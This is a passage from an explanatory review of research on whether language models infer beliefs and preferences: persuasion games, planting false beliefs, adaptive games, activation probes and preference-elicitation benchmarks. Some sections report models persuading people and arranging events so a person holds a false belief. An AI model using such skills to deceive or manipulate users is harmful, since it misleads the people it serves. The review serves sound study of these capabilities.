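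Moore and colleagues then worked out how the program would have responded to the same conversations. In the games with assigned values and hidden states, the facts o3 revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, and the facts human persuaders revealed did no better. Most of these wins therefore didn't come from choosing the right facts for the listener. When targets used their own views, a persuader could also try to change what they valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument that can be used on anyone, whatever they know or want.

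Success at persuasion is weak evidence of theory of mind. An assistant that lists every strength of a laptop will persuade some fathers to buy it without learning that it is for their daughters. A company that counts only sales can't distinguish this assistant from one that understood what the fathers wanted.

In both experiments with human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was small enough to be chance when the target's states were hidden. It was statistically reliable only when the states were shown. The researchers discarded many games, mostly because targets' first choices didn't match the values they were supposed to have. In the third experiment they kept 146 of 422 games, and o3's 94% comes from 18 of them.

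### Creating a belief without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) removes conversation from the task, so models can't succeed through rhetoric. It reverses the story of Sally and Ann by requiring the model to create the false belief instead of reporting it. In an example from the instructions to participants, Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception, so that she doesn't see it being moved.

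Slater and colleagues wrote 120 goals of this kind and placed each in five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding. Some goals combined up to three beliefs, or concerned what one person thinks another believes. For each goal, they also wrote an ordinary test, with a story in which the goal comes about and questions about who believes what. A model passed this test only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the results for goals that involve a false belief.

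| | Creating the beliefs | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

The four models in the table date from 2025. Two older Claude models almost never succeeded at creating a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the questions and the worst of the four on the actions. It could predict what Olivia would believe after a series of events, but often couldn't arrange the events. GPT-5 scored about the same on both. It succeeded in 74 tasks whose questions it had got wrong, so its failures on the questions are weak evidence of what it can do.

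The 40 human participants are not a demanding comparison, because they had one attempt at each task and used an unfamiliar tool, in which they dragged characters between rooms. The researchers had switched to this tool after people did unexpectedly badly with text alone. Still, the participants' success varied less across settings than the stronger models' did. Slater and colleagues suspect that the models rely partly on associations with particular words, because a general grasp of who sees what should work as well at a wedding as in a hospital.

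GPT-5's result shows that a 2025 model can plan several steps ahead to control what someone sees and therefore believes. The experiment didn't test whether the model can predict what Olivia will do, because its characters have no desires and go wherever they are told. A shopping assistant would also have to predict whether Olivia goes to the break room to fetch the laptop.

### Games against an opponent who adapts

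A player in a repeated game can infer how the other side thinks from its past moves and use this to choose the next move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee gains from guessing the employer's move correctly. The employer was a program that adjusts to what the employee seems to expect, so an employee who always makes the same choice does badly.

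Some models shirked in almost every round. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, worked in about 5% of rounds and a DeepSeek chat model in about 1%, and both earned much less than people. GPT-5 alternated more between working and shirking and did about as well as people. When Sohail and colleagues told the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, all of them improved, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level.

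The instruction may have made GPT-4.1 think about the employer, since it predicted the employer's moves better than chance. But the DeepSeek model predicted no better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance, yet both still earned more than before. The instruction probably helped them by making them vary their moves, since across all the groups, those that switched more often tended to earn more. A player can therefore score higher by being less predictable, even if it has no idea what its opponent is thinking.

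The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual words because models have habitual responses to those words. The opponents were three programs. The simplest didn't reason about the other player, the second did, and the third also considered what the player expected it to do. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, and the DeepSeek model did much worse. GPT-5 did better than people against every program. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because each person played all three programs in turn and had to readjust, while each run of GPT-5 played only one.

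Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the moves. In the inspection game, a model in which the player considers how his moves influence the employer fitted both people and GPT-5 best. This model describes the pattern of GPT-5's choices, but GPT-5 may have arrived at them differently. A simulated player that followed this model, with the settings fitted to GPT-5, switched moves in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

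Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured how well models play a game separately from how well they understand their opponent. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider does. The opponents are again programs, but the researchers know at every moment each program's beliefs about the player and its probability of choosing each place. So besides counting points, they can check a model's forecasts and its reports about the opponent's beliefs against the correct values.

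Training on examples of good moves made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, play much better against an opponent that reasons about how others learn, but did not teach it to predict that opponent's choices well. Xie and colleagues asked it how likely the opponent was to choose each place, and measured the error as the average squared difference between its forecasts and the true probabilities. A trained version that had also learned to write out a strategy had an error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before training. Answering "50%" every time would have given an error of 0.052.

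They also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. When they gave it the rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs, it calculated the probabilities almost perfectly. When they told it what the opponent currently believed, it made the best choice in the circumstances 96% of the time, up from 67%. This gain is based on only 54 decisions from six matches.

Without this help, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the earlier rounds, and its reports of them were less accurate than answering "50%" every time. Asking it to write down these beliefs before forecasting the next move didn't reliably improve the forecasts. A fuller set of prompts, which also asked for the opponent's strategy and the best reply, helped it win more points as the hider, but the gain as the seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Similar prompts badly hurt an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, against a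 simple opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. So making a model spell out its reasoning about others doesn't always help.

GPT-5.4 and o3 show the same weakness, a year apart and in very different games. Both use information about the other side's mental states well when they are given it, but have trouble getting it themselves. GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors is a reason not to generalise too far, but Sohail and colleagues inferred its beliefs about its opponents from its moves rather than asking for them, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 could have reported those beliefs correctly.

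This result differs from the DialToM results in the previous section, where GPT-5 recognised most mental states in conversations but did badly at forecasting what people would say next. The two kinds of task make different steps difficult. In hide-and-seek, an opponent's belief determines its next move by a fixed rule, but the model has to infer that belief from a string of earlier moves. In a counselling session, people talk openly about how they feel, but many different replies could follow. A shopping assistant can face either difficulty. If a father says that his daughter will carry the laptop to school, the assistant can rule out the heavy ones. If he only rejects suggestions, the assistant has to infer what he wants from his choices, as GPT-5.4 had to infer beliefs from moves in hide-and-seek.

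### Looking for beliefs inside the model

All these experiments judge a model by its answers and moves, but researchers can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every word of a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether, for example, Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. If the probe is right about stories it has not seen before, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

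In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang studied two small models with about seven billion parameters each. Their probes could read from the models' activations both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true in the story. When they changed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on questions about beliefs changed dramatically.

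Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how such information might get from the story to the answer. They gave a larger model, Llama-3-70B from 2024, short stories in which two characters each change something and may not see what the other does. In their account, the model gives each character, object and state a kind of serial number as it reads. To answer a question, it uses the numbers of the character and the object to look back and find the matching state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further marker lets the model attribute the second character's knowledge to the first. They tested this by copying activations from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

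This mechanism does keep track of who knows what, at least in very regular stories. It resembles looking up an entry under "Sally" and "marble", with no theory of why Sally wants the marble or what she will do to get it.

Researchers have also used probes to find what a model has inferred about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on a chat version of Llama 2 (2023). They could read estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's activations during a conversation. They displayed these estimates beside the chat and let users change them, which also changed the model's answers.

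A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations, and the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies a belief, such as the sentence saying that Sally left the room. Changing the activations provides better evidence, because if the model's answers then change in the expected way, the information probably helps produce them. All three groups ran this test.

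Even then, the result applies only to the kind of question the researchers asked. GPT-4o could contain a readable record of what Jason believes about the box and still fail to infer from his walk to the basket which fruit he likes. Nobody has yet combined the two methods by checking whether the model uses the same internal record for both prediction and inference in the fruit experiment. The user profiles contain the kind of facts a shop could get from a registration form, but two fathers of the same age, education and income may want different laptops.

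## Inferring preferences from the choices people make

A shop can tell such fathers apart by watching which laptops they pick and which they pass over. How much it can conclude from a few choices depends on how consistently it expects people to choose.

### What one choice is worth

Suppose a shopper is choosing between a light laptop and a fast one. The assistant knows that she values one of them one unit of utility more than the other, but not which one, and it gives each a 50% probability. She picks the light one. If β is 1, the logit rule gives a 73% chance of this choice if she prefers the light laptop and a 27% chance if she prefers the fast one. Because the two possibilities were equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives a 73% probability that she prefers the light one. If β is 3, that probability is 95%.

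Now she goes on to choose between similar pairs. Each time she picks a light laptop, the odds that she prefers light ones rise by a factor of exp(β), and each time she picks a fast one they fall by the same factor. If she has picked light laptops n more times than fast ones, then

P(prefers light) = 1/(1 + exp(−βn))

Three light laptops in a row give about 95% if β is 1, and over 99.9% if β is 3.

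An assistant that overestimates how consistent people are will therefore become sure too soon. If the shopper's β is really 1 and the assistant assumes 3, then after three choices it puts the chance that it has misjudged her at about 1 in 8,000, when the real chance is about 1 in 21. It may then stop showing her fast laptops, so she can't correct it by choosing one. The formula also assumes that her choices are independent. If the page always lists a light laptop first and she clicks on whatever comes first, three clicks provide little more evidence than one.

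### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024; conference publication 2025) compared five 2024 models with human decisions on over 13,000 pairs of gambles. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

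The researchers asked the models to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 of these problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Part of this gap comes from how the two were measured. GPT-4o gave one definite prediction per problem, while the human figure is based on the share of people who chose each gamble, and shares can't match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly even if most people follow it. But when Liu and colleagues asked for shares instead, the models' predictions favoured expected value only slightly less.

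Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell to 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Reasoning removed much of this noise, but the models then predicted more rational choices than people make. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning raised the correlation with real choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but also increased the average squared error. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were.

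They then tested the opposite direction, from choices to preferences, with an experiment that psychologists had run on people in 2017. Someone chooses between bags of candy, and an observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes candy X. Taking X alone over a bag with two other candies is strong evidence, while taking X when nothing else is on offer is no evidence. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, ranked 47 such choices, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking people had given. In a second version, where the options were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

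GPT-4o predicted people's choices rather badly but interpreted choices almost exactly as people do. These results are compatible because the gamble experiment compared the model with what people do, while the candy experiment compared it with what people think about each other. People expect others to be more rational than they are, and GPT-4o makes the same mistake. People's own candy rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a rational model. Nobody in the candy experiment checked whether the chooser liked X, so the 0.97 measures only agreement between GPT-4o and people, and both could be wrong. A ranking also doesn't show how sure the observer is. Three choices of a light laptop are better evidence of a preference than one, regardless of whether β is 1 or 3, so an observer with the wrong β could still produce the right order.

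These results come from 2024 models and may not hold for current ones. GPT-5 erred in the same direction in the violin experiment described earlier, where it predicted answers closer to the logical one than those people gave. Since writing out the steps pushed the 2024 models towards the rational answer, reasoning models may lean further that way. But they may also have learned more about how people go wrong.

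### Learning what a traveller wants

The candy experiment covers one choice at a time, but an assistant has to learn from several together. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which one he prefers. He never explains why, so the assistant has to infer what he cares about from his choices. The 624 simulated users each had different preferences and always chose according to them. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

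For comparison, the researchers built a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating every possible set of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. No one could do better with the same information. They also asked people to play the assistant for some of the simulated users.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
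| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught with correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught by the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, where guessing would score 33%. Asking them to reason step by step, describing the flights purely in numbers, and continuing for 30 rounds didn't help meaningfully. People weren't very good at this either, and Llama 3 70B outperformed them. All the models date from 2024 except GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

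The last two rows show the effect of training. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma, a small model from Google, to imitate conversations between users and another assistant. In one version, that assistant had access to the user's preferences from the start and always recommended the right flight. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's conversations worked better, both for Gemma and for the two other small models they trained. This is probably because the user's choices can't justify a perfect recommendation in the first round, so a model that copies one gets no practice inferring preferences from choices, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guesses always follow from what the user has done so far.

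What Gemma learned also helped it with choices other than flights. Its final score rose from 37% to 66% on hotels, which it had not seen in training, and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with descriptions of real products. The shoppers were still simulated, with goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL.

Qiu and colleagues also tried the assistants on five hundred real people, who first stated their preferences about flights and then chose a flight from each of five sets of three. The Bayesian Assistant and the trained models did much worse with them than with the simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted what they had just said they wanted. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but then failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to most people wanting similar things, such as a cheap flight. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason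 like Bayesians* also reports that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. A company that measured only average accuracy might be satisfied with such an assistant, even though it would keep giving poor advice to a traveller who would pay more to avoid a stopover.

With real people, the trained models improved from round to round, but only some ended up better than the untrained versions. The trained models also beat the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. The Bayesian Assistant rules out any set of preferences that doesn't fit a choice, which amounts to an infinite β. That was correct for the simulated users, but one careless click by a real traveller can permanently rule out his true preferences.

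Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the activations of the trained versions of Gemma. The version taught by the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version taught with correct answers. Probes could extract estimates of the user's preferences from both versions, though less accurately from the one taught with correct answers. The researchers then used these estimates to calculate the best flight explicitly. The Bayesian-taught version's recommendations were already about as good as its estimates allowed. The other version's activations contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian-taught version's estimates, its recommendations improved but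 were still not as good as that version's.

This resembles the gap between recognising a mental state and predicting behaviour from it. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar when they had the simulated user ask the model to rate, for example, how much he cared about price from 1 to 5. A flight calculated from the model's answers was generally a better recommendation than the one the model proposed.

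### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

If models are better at describing preferences than at acting on them, a program could handle the part they do less well. In Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid system, the language model supplies the possible preferences, 20 in most of the experiments, and the likelihood of each action. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

In the first test, someone walks through a building with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. She can see at the start that the Chinese one is open, but she walks on until the Japanese one comes into view. It is closed, so she turns back and eats Chinese food. She evidently likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The hybrid, using GPT-4o, gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o on its own gave it 1.2%, down from an initial 5%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and she turned back anyway, the hybrid's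 probability for that ranking correctly dropped to 0.3%.

Across ten such walks, the hybrid's probabilities correlated at .94 with those of an ideal observer. Leaving the last step to code made a large difference for several smaller models but none for GPT-4o, which could do the arithmetic itself once it had the likelihoods. GPT-4o's difficulty was apparently in organising the problem.

Gelpí and colleagues also used 300 questions in which the task is to infer what a person searching an apartment is looking for. The hybrid answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Its gain over GPT-4 varied by type of question. On questions where the person's belief changes during the search, the hybrid scored 80.4%, better than people, while GPT-4 scored 2.7%. On questions where the person holds a false belief, the hybrid scored only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for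 GPT-4 and 76.7% for people.

In the test most like shopping, someone wants to discover the favourite foods of a colleague, Alice, by watching four of her lunches. She eats Thai food once, and on the other three days she eats something else because of illness, the location or what is available. The hybrid gave a combined probability of 37% to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while GPT-4o alone gave them 5% and put 62% on plain or comfort food. A shop would make the same mistake as GPT-4o if it decided that a customer likes heavy laptops because he bought one on a day when it had only heavy ones in stock. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single story in which Alice was a language model.

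Hybrids have drawbacks too. This one has to query the language model again for every hypothesis, and it can't infer a preference that the model didn't propose. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposals may be stereotypes. Another hybrid, *AutoToM* (2025), also has a language model propose a few hypotheses and then discards the unlikely ones. It isn't limited to a fixed list of mental states, so it can handle a wider range of questions.

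### What choices alone can't settle

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they like. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of watching a person will reveal what they want without some assumption of this kind.

One way to model a person is to split her into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what she wants, and p turns those wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The result is her policy, π = p(R), which is what she would do in every possible situation. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

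Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats any reward function the way p treats its opposite. Apply it to the reverse of what she wants:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A shopper who likes light laptops and usually picks what she likes behaves exactly like one who hates light laptops and usually picks what she hates. The logit rule has the same property, because changing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability unchanged. As explained in the first section, we can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from choices. If β can be negative, we therefore can't tell whether she prefers the light laptop at all, whereas with a positive β we would be unsure only of how much she prefers it.

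More data can't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simpler theories doesn't rule out the perverse shopper either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the theory. Reversing both parts adds only a couple of minus signs. Some useless theories are even simpler than the sensible one, for example that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. The sensible theory is long because it has to describe all her human biases. This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has a precise definition of one.

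People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Assuming that people choose what they like more often than what they hate is enough to rule out the perverse shopper. A language model probably learns this assumption too, since people constantly explain one another's choices in its training text. GPT-4o interpreted the choices in the candy experiment much as people do, which is some evidence for this.

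Many less absurd disagreements remain. Suppose a customer always buys the extended warranty. He may value peace of mind, or he may greatly overestimate how often laptops break. An assistant that believes the first explanation should offer him the warranty again, while one that believes the second should tell him how often laptops actually break. People disagree about such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also warn that an observer with the wrong assumptions can become very confident in a badly wrong conclusion, as happened on a small scale with the wrong β.

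The assistant could ask him, which is covered in the next section. But talking is also behaviour, so believing his answer requires another assumption, though usually a safe one.

### Inferring what the assistant prefers

A customer who wonders whether to trust an assistant has the same problem in reverse, because she has to guess what it is trying to achieve from its recommendations. In the theoretical preprint *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) ask when she can do so. In their model, the assistant has a fixed ranking of products but may misread the list it receives, overlooking some items or considering others that aren't there. It then recommends the highest-ranked item it considered. The only restriction is that if it considers an item when given a short list, it also considers that item when given any longer list that contains the short one.

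Suppose a customer ranks three laptops in the order light, fast, cheap, and gives an assistant every possible list of them. It recommends the light laptop whenever that is on the list and the fast one otherwise, even when the list contains only the cheap one. She has no reason to complain, since she likes each recommendation at least as much as anything on the list. She can also infer that the assistant ranks the light laptop above the fast one. It picked the fast laptop when that was the only one listed, so it must also have considered the fast laptop when both were listed, and it picked the light one.

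The customer learns nothing about where the assistant ranks the cheap laptop. It may rank all three laptops as she does, or it may rank the cheap one first but always overlook it. Kops and Tsakas prove that, in their model, this kind of reasoning from short lists to longer ones reveals everything that recommendations can reveal. An assistant's recommendations can therefore all suit the customer even though its ranking differs from hers. If developers then taught this assistant to consider every laptop on a list, it would start recommending the cheap one, and the customer would be worse off.

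The customer can recover the assistant's whole ranking if the assistant only recommends items on the list and never reverses its choice between two laptops from one list to another. But this still relies on the restriction about short and long lists, which a real assistant may well break, because a laptop that makes the shortlist out of ten can easily miss it out of five hundred. Kops and Tsakas show that without the restriction, the customer can learn nothing about the ranking from recommendations on the list.

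Even in the favourable case, the customer would have to compare the assistant's answers across many lists. Twenty laptops can be combined into over a million lists. The paper's model also assumes that the same list always gets the same answer, but language models often answer the same list differently.

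## Asking users what they want during a conversation

An assistant that can't tell why a customer always buys the extended warranty can ask him. To do this well, it has to notice that it lacks information, choose a question that will reveal it, stop once it knows enough, and then use the answers. Models most often fail at the start, because they usually don't ask at all.

### How often models ask

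Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The language models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of such cases. In the rest, they answered straight away and filled the gaps with assumptions.

To study this closely, the researchers needed to know exactly what each vague request left out. They therefore built their benchmark, VagueBench, from complete requests. Out of more than 100,000 queries, they kept 4,930 that stated a clear task and gave enough detail to carry it out. Each contained an average of 1.4 tasks, which they call intents, and 4.6 details. They then used a language model to write two vaguer versions of each query.

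In one complete request, the user asks for a recommendation of a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in downtown Palo Alto, suitable for business dining, at around $120 per person and ideally with a private room. An "intent-vague" version keeps these details but hides the task, so the user might want suggestions, a booking or an opinion. The "fully vague" version, "Palo Alto Japanese food", also leaves out the exact area, the occasion, the budget and the private room. On average, intent-vague requests keep 77% of the original information, and fully vague ones keep 19%.

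A simulated user, played by the language model GLM-5.1, has the complete request but reveals each piece only when the assistant asks about it. If the assistant asks about the budget, the user replies "around $120 per person". If it asks "any requirements for your meal?", the user mentions only the business occasion, not the request for a private room. If a question doesn't match any hidden piece, the user gives a reply such as "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the assistant answers, has learned everything, or reaches ten turns.

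Zhang and colleagues first record whether the assistant's opening reply is a question or an answer. If it asks, they also compute how much it learns per turn:

information per turn = (intents learned + details learned)/(turns spent asking)

An assistant that asks about the area and the occasion together, and then about the budget, learns three details in two turns and scores 1.5. Finally, the F1 score described earlier for OmniToM measures how well the answer matches the complete request. Ignoring the private room lowers recall, and assuming that the user is vegetarian lowers precision.

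In the table, the first figure in each cell is for intent-vague requests and the second for fully vague ones.

| Model | Asked first | Information per turn | Answer coverage (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% / 10.8% | 0.06 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% / 8.4% | 0.08 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% / 3.6% | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.54 |

All three are 2026 models. Four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, asked even less often, at most 3.6% of the time. The figures in the middle column may be unreliable because they cover only conversations in which the model asked. There were 250 requests of each kind, but Gemini's 0.80 comes from nine conversations and GPT-5.4's 0.06 from four.

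The scoring is also strict. If an assistant lists some restaurants and then asks about the budget, Zhang and colleagues count this as answering rather than asking, though many people who type "Palo Alto Japanese food" would be happy with such a reply. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague requests called for a question first, but they were subject to the curse of knowledge, because they had seen the complete versions and knew what an immediate answer would miss. The coverage scores also suggest that strong models guess rather well. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 on fully vague requests, while Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, scored only 0.58 on the complete ones.

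### Choosing questions and knowing when to stop

Other benchmarks have the model question a user, which shows how good its questions are. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated user one to three hidden preferences and a question on a topic such as travel, medical care or shopping. The assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each of the user's replies, it also wrote a full answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer met all the user's preferences.

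In one example, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini learned this preference by its third question, after asking about cuisine, formality, and then dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from the region the user named, and festivals, and only then about dietary restrictions. Each of its questions followed naturally from the previous reply, but they went further into a detail that mattered little.

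The success rates of the four models, all small ones from 2023 and 2024, depended heavily on the topic. With three preferences, all the models reached about 90% on medical care, but 20% to 50% on shopping. Tsaknakis and colleagues give an overall range of 32% to 98%, although their lowest shopping figure is below that. In a real shop, the assistant would have to decide for itself when to stop, but here the conversation ended as soon as GPT-4o approved an answer.

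Deciding when to stop asking questions matters more in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses problems from logic, mathematics, biology and medicine, along with the game of twenty questions. Because the problems are missing facts rather than a user's preferences, Huang and colleagues can work out exactly what a model needs to know. They call a set of missing facts sufficient if learning those facts would settle the answer, whatever the facts turn out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, k, measures how much information is missing.

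Suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are always enough to identify it: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. So k is 3. The model may need fewer questions if it asks about gills first, because only the shark has them.

Models almost always recognised that the logic problems were missing facts. When asked how many, they answered none only 0.6% of the time on average. But when k, the number of missing facts they needed, was 2, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They were also poor at picking out which facts they needed. No model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when k was 2, or more than 20% of the time when k was 3. Telling them k helped only a little. In the full conversations, many models stopped asking questions before they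 could know the answer. Poor reasoning wasn't the main reason, since they solved the logic problems correctly when they had all the missing facts.

A poor first question did little harm. Huang and colleagues compared conversations that began with a useful question with those in which only the second question was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by at most five percentage points. With larger gaps, the models that kept finding useful questions in later turns did best. In the game twenty questions, models usually narrowed the options quickly but then struggled to separate the last few similar ones.

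These results make the low ask rates on VagueBench more puzzling, because models evidently can recognise when information is missing. The instructions may explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues asked their models outright how much was missing, while VagueBench users only made a request. This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, where a model can identify what a character knows but doesn't use that information. The two tasks are only loosely comparable, though, because a logic problem has one correct answer, while several laptops may suit the same father.

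### Preferences for later and preferences that change

Some questions are useful only for later tasks. An assistant booking a restaurant doesn't yet need to know that the user avoids crowded events, but it will if an invitation arrives next month while the user is offline. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents (assistants that can carry out tasks as well as talk) collect such information in advance.

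The benchmark has 20 fictional users with 284 lasting preferences in total. Each user first has about 28 ordinary sessions with the agent, on topics such as travel, shopping and scheduling. The user never volunteers these preferences but answers truthfully if the agent asks about one. The agent keeps a record of the sessions. It must then complete tasks alone, each of which depends on one of the preferences.

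Wu and colleagues tested each of eight models under four conditions: with no special instruction, allowed to ask about lasting preferences, told to ask one such question in every session, and given the relevant preference. The table shows how often three of the models acted as the user wanted in later tasks.

| Model | No instruction | Permission to ask | Order to ask | Preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
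| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |

Telling the models the user's preference raised success by 62 to 77 percentage points across all eight models. Allowing or ordering them to ask questions achieved at most 15.5% of that improvement. When asking was optional, the models rarely asked, except for the two Gemini models. When ordered to ask, seven of the eight models asked roughly one question per session, but only 6–10% of their questions addressed a hidden preference.

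Wu and colleagues chose the preferences and tasks so that an uninformed agent would usually get them wrong, which partly explains the low starting scores. The 6–10% is also hard to interpret because each fictional user has about 14 hidden preferences, and a question about anything else counts as a miss. With a real user, some of those questions would have revealed something useful.

All these tests assume that users already know what they want. In the shopping and travel tasks of *ACCORD* (2026), preferences can also change or form along the way. The simulated user may have left out a firm requirement, such as a shoe size, or a flexible preference. If he wants something that isn't available, the agent has to tell him and find out what he would accept instead. He may also form a preference only when the agent shows him something new. For example, someone shopping for running shoes might not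 think of carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a pair that has them.

The shopping agent searches over a million products, and the travel agent chooses from about 14 options for each booking. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, met all of a user's preferences in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. Its average scores for each kind of preference, where 1 means fully satisfied, show which kinds it did not fully satisfy.

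| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, left out at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible, left out at first | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, needs a compromise | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The flexible preferences score high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. *ACCORD* describes preferences formed during the task as the hardest kind in both domains, but its results show this clearly only for shopping, where there were just 35 of them. Direct questions can't uncover these preferences because the user hasn't formed them yet. For example, a father who doesn't know that touchscreen laptops exist can't ask for one. The agent has to tell the user what it is finding, but Claude sent only about two messages per completed shopping task, compared with four or five in travel.

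### Remembering and following a preference

An assistant can also fail after it has learned what the user wants. Some benchmarks, such as PrefEval (2025), give the model a preference and test whether it follows that preference later in a long conversation. They don't measure whether the model would have discovered the preference by itself.

Wu and colleagues tested how well models learn a preference separately from how well they act on it. When the researchers supplied the preference just before the task, the eight models acted on it 83–97% of the time. In another test, models were instructed to ask about preferences in one session and later had to find what they had learned in a long record. The seven that followed the instruction acted on those preferences 70–87% of the time. The lower figures may mean that information gets lost in the record, but each rests on only about 30 to 45 preferences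 because the models had learned so few. Even so, a 2026 model follows a single preference fairly reliably once it has it, and failing to learn the preference in the first place causes a much larger loss.

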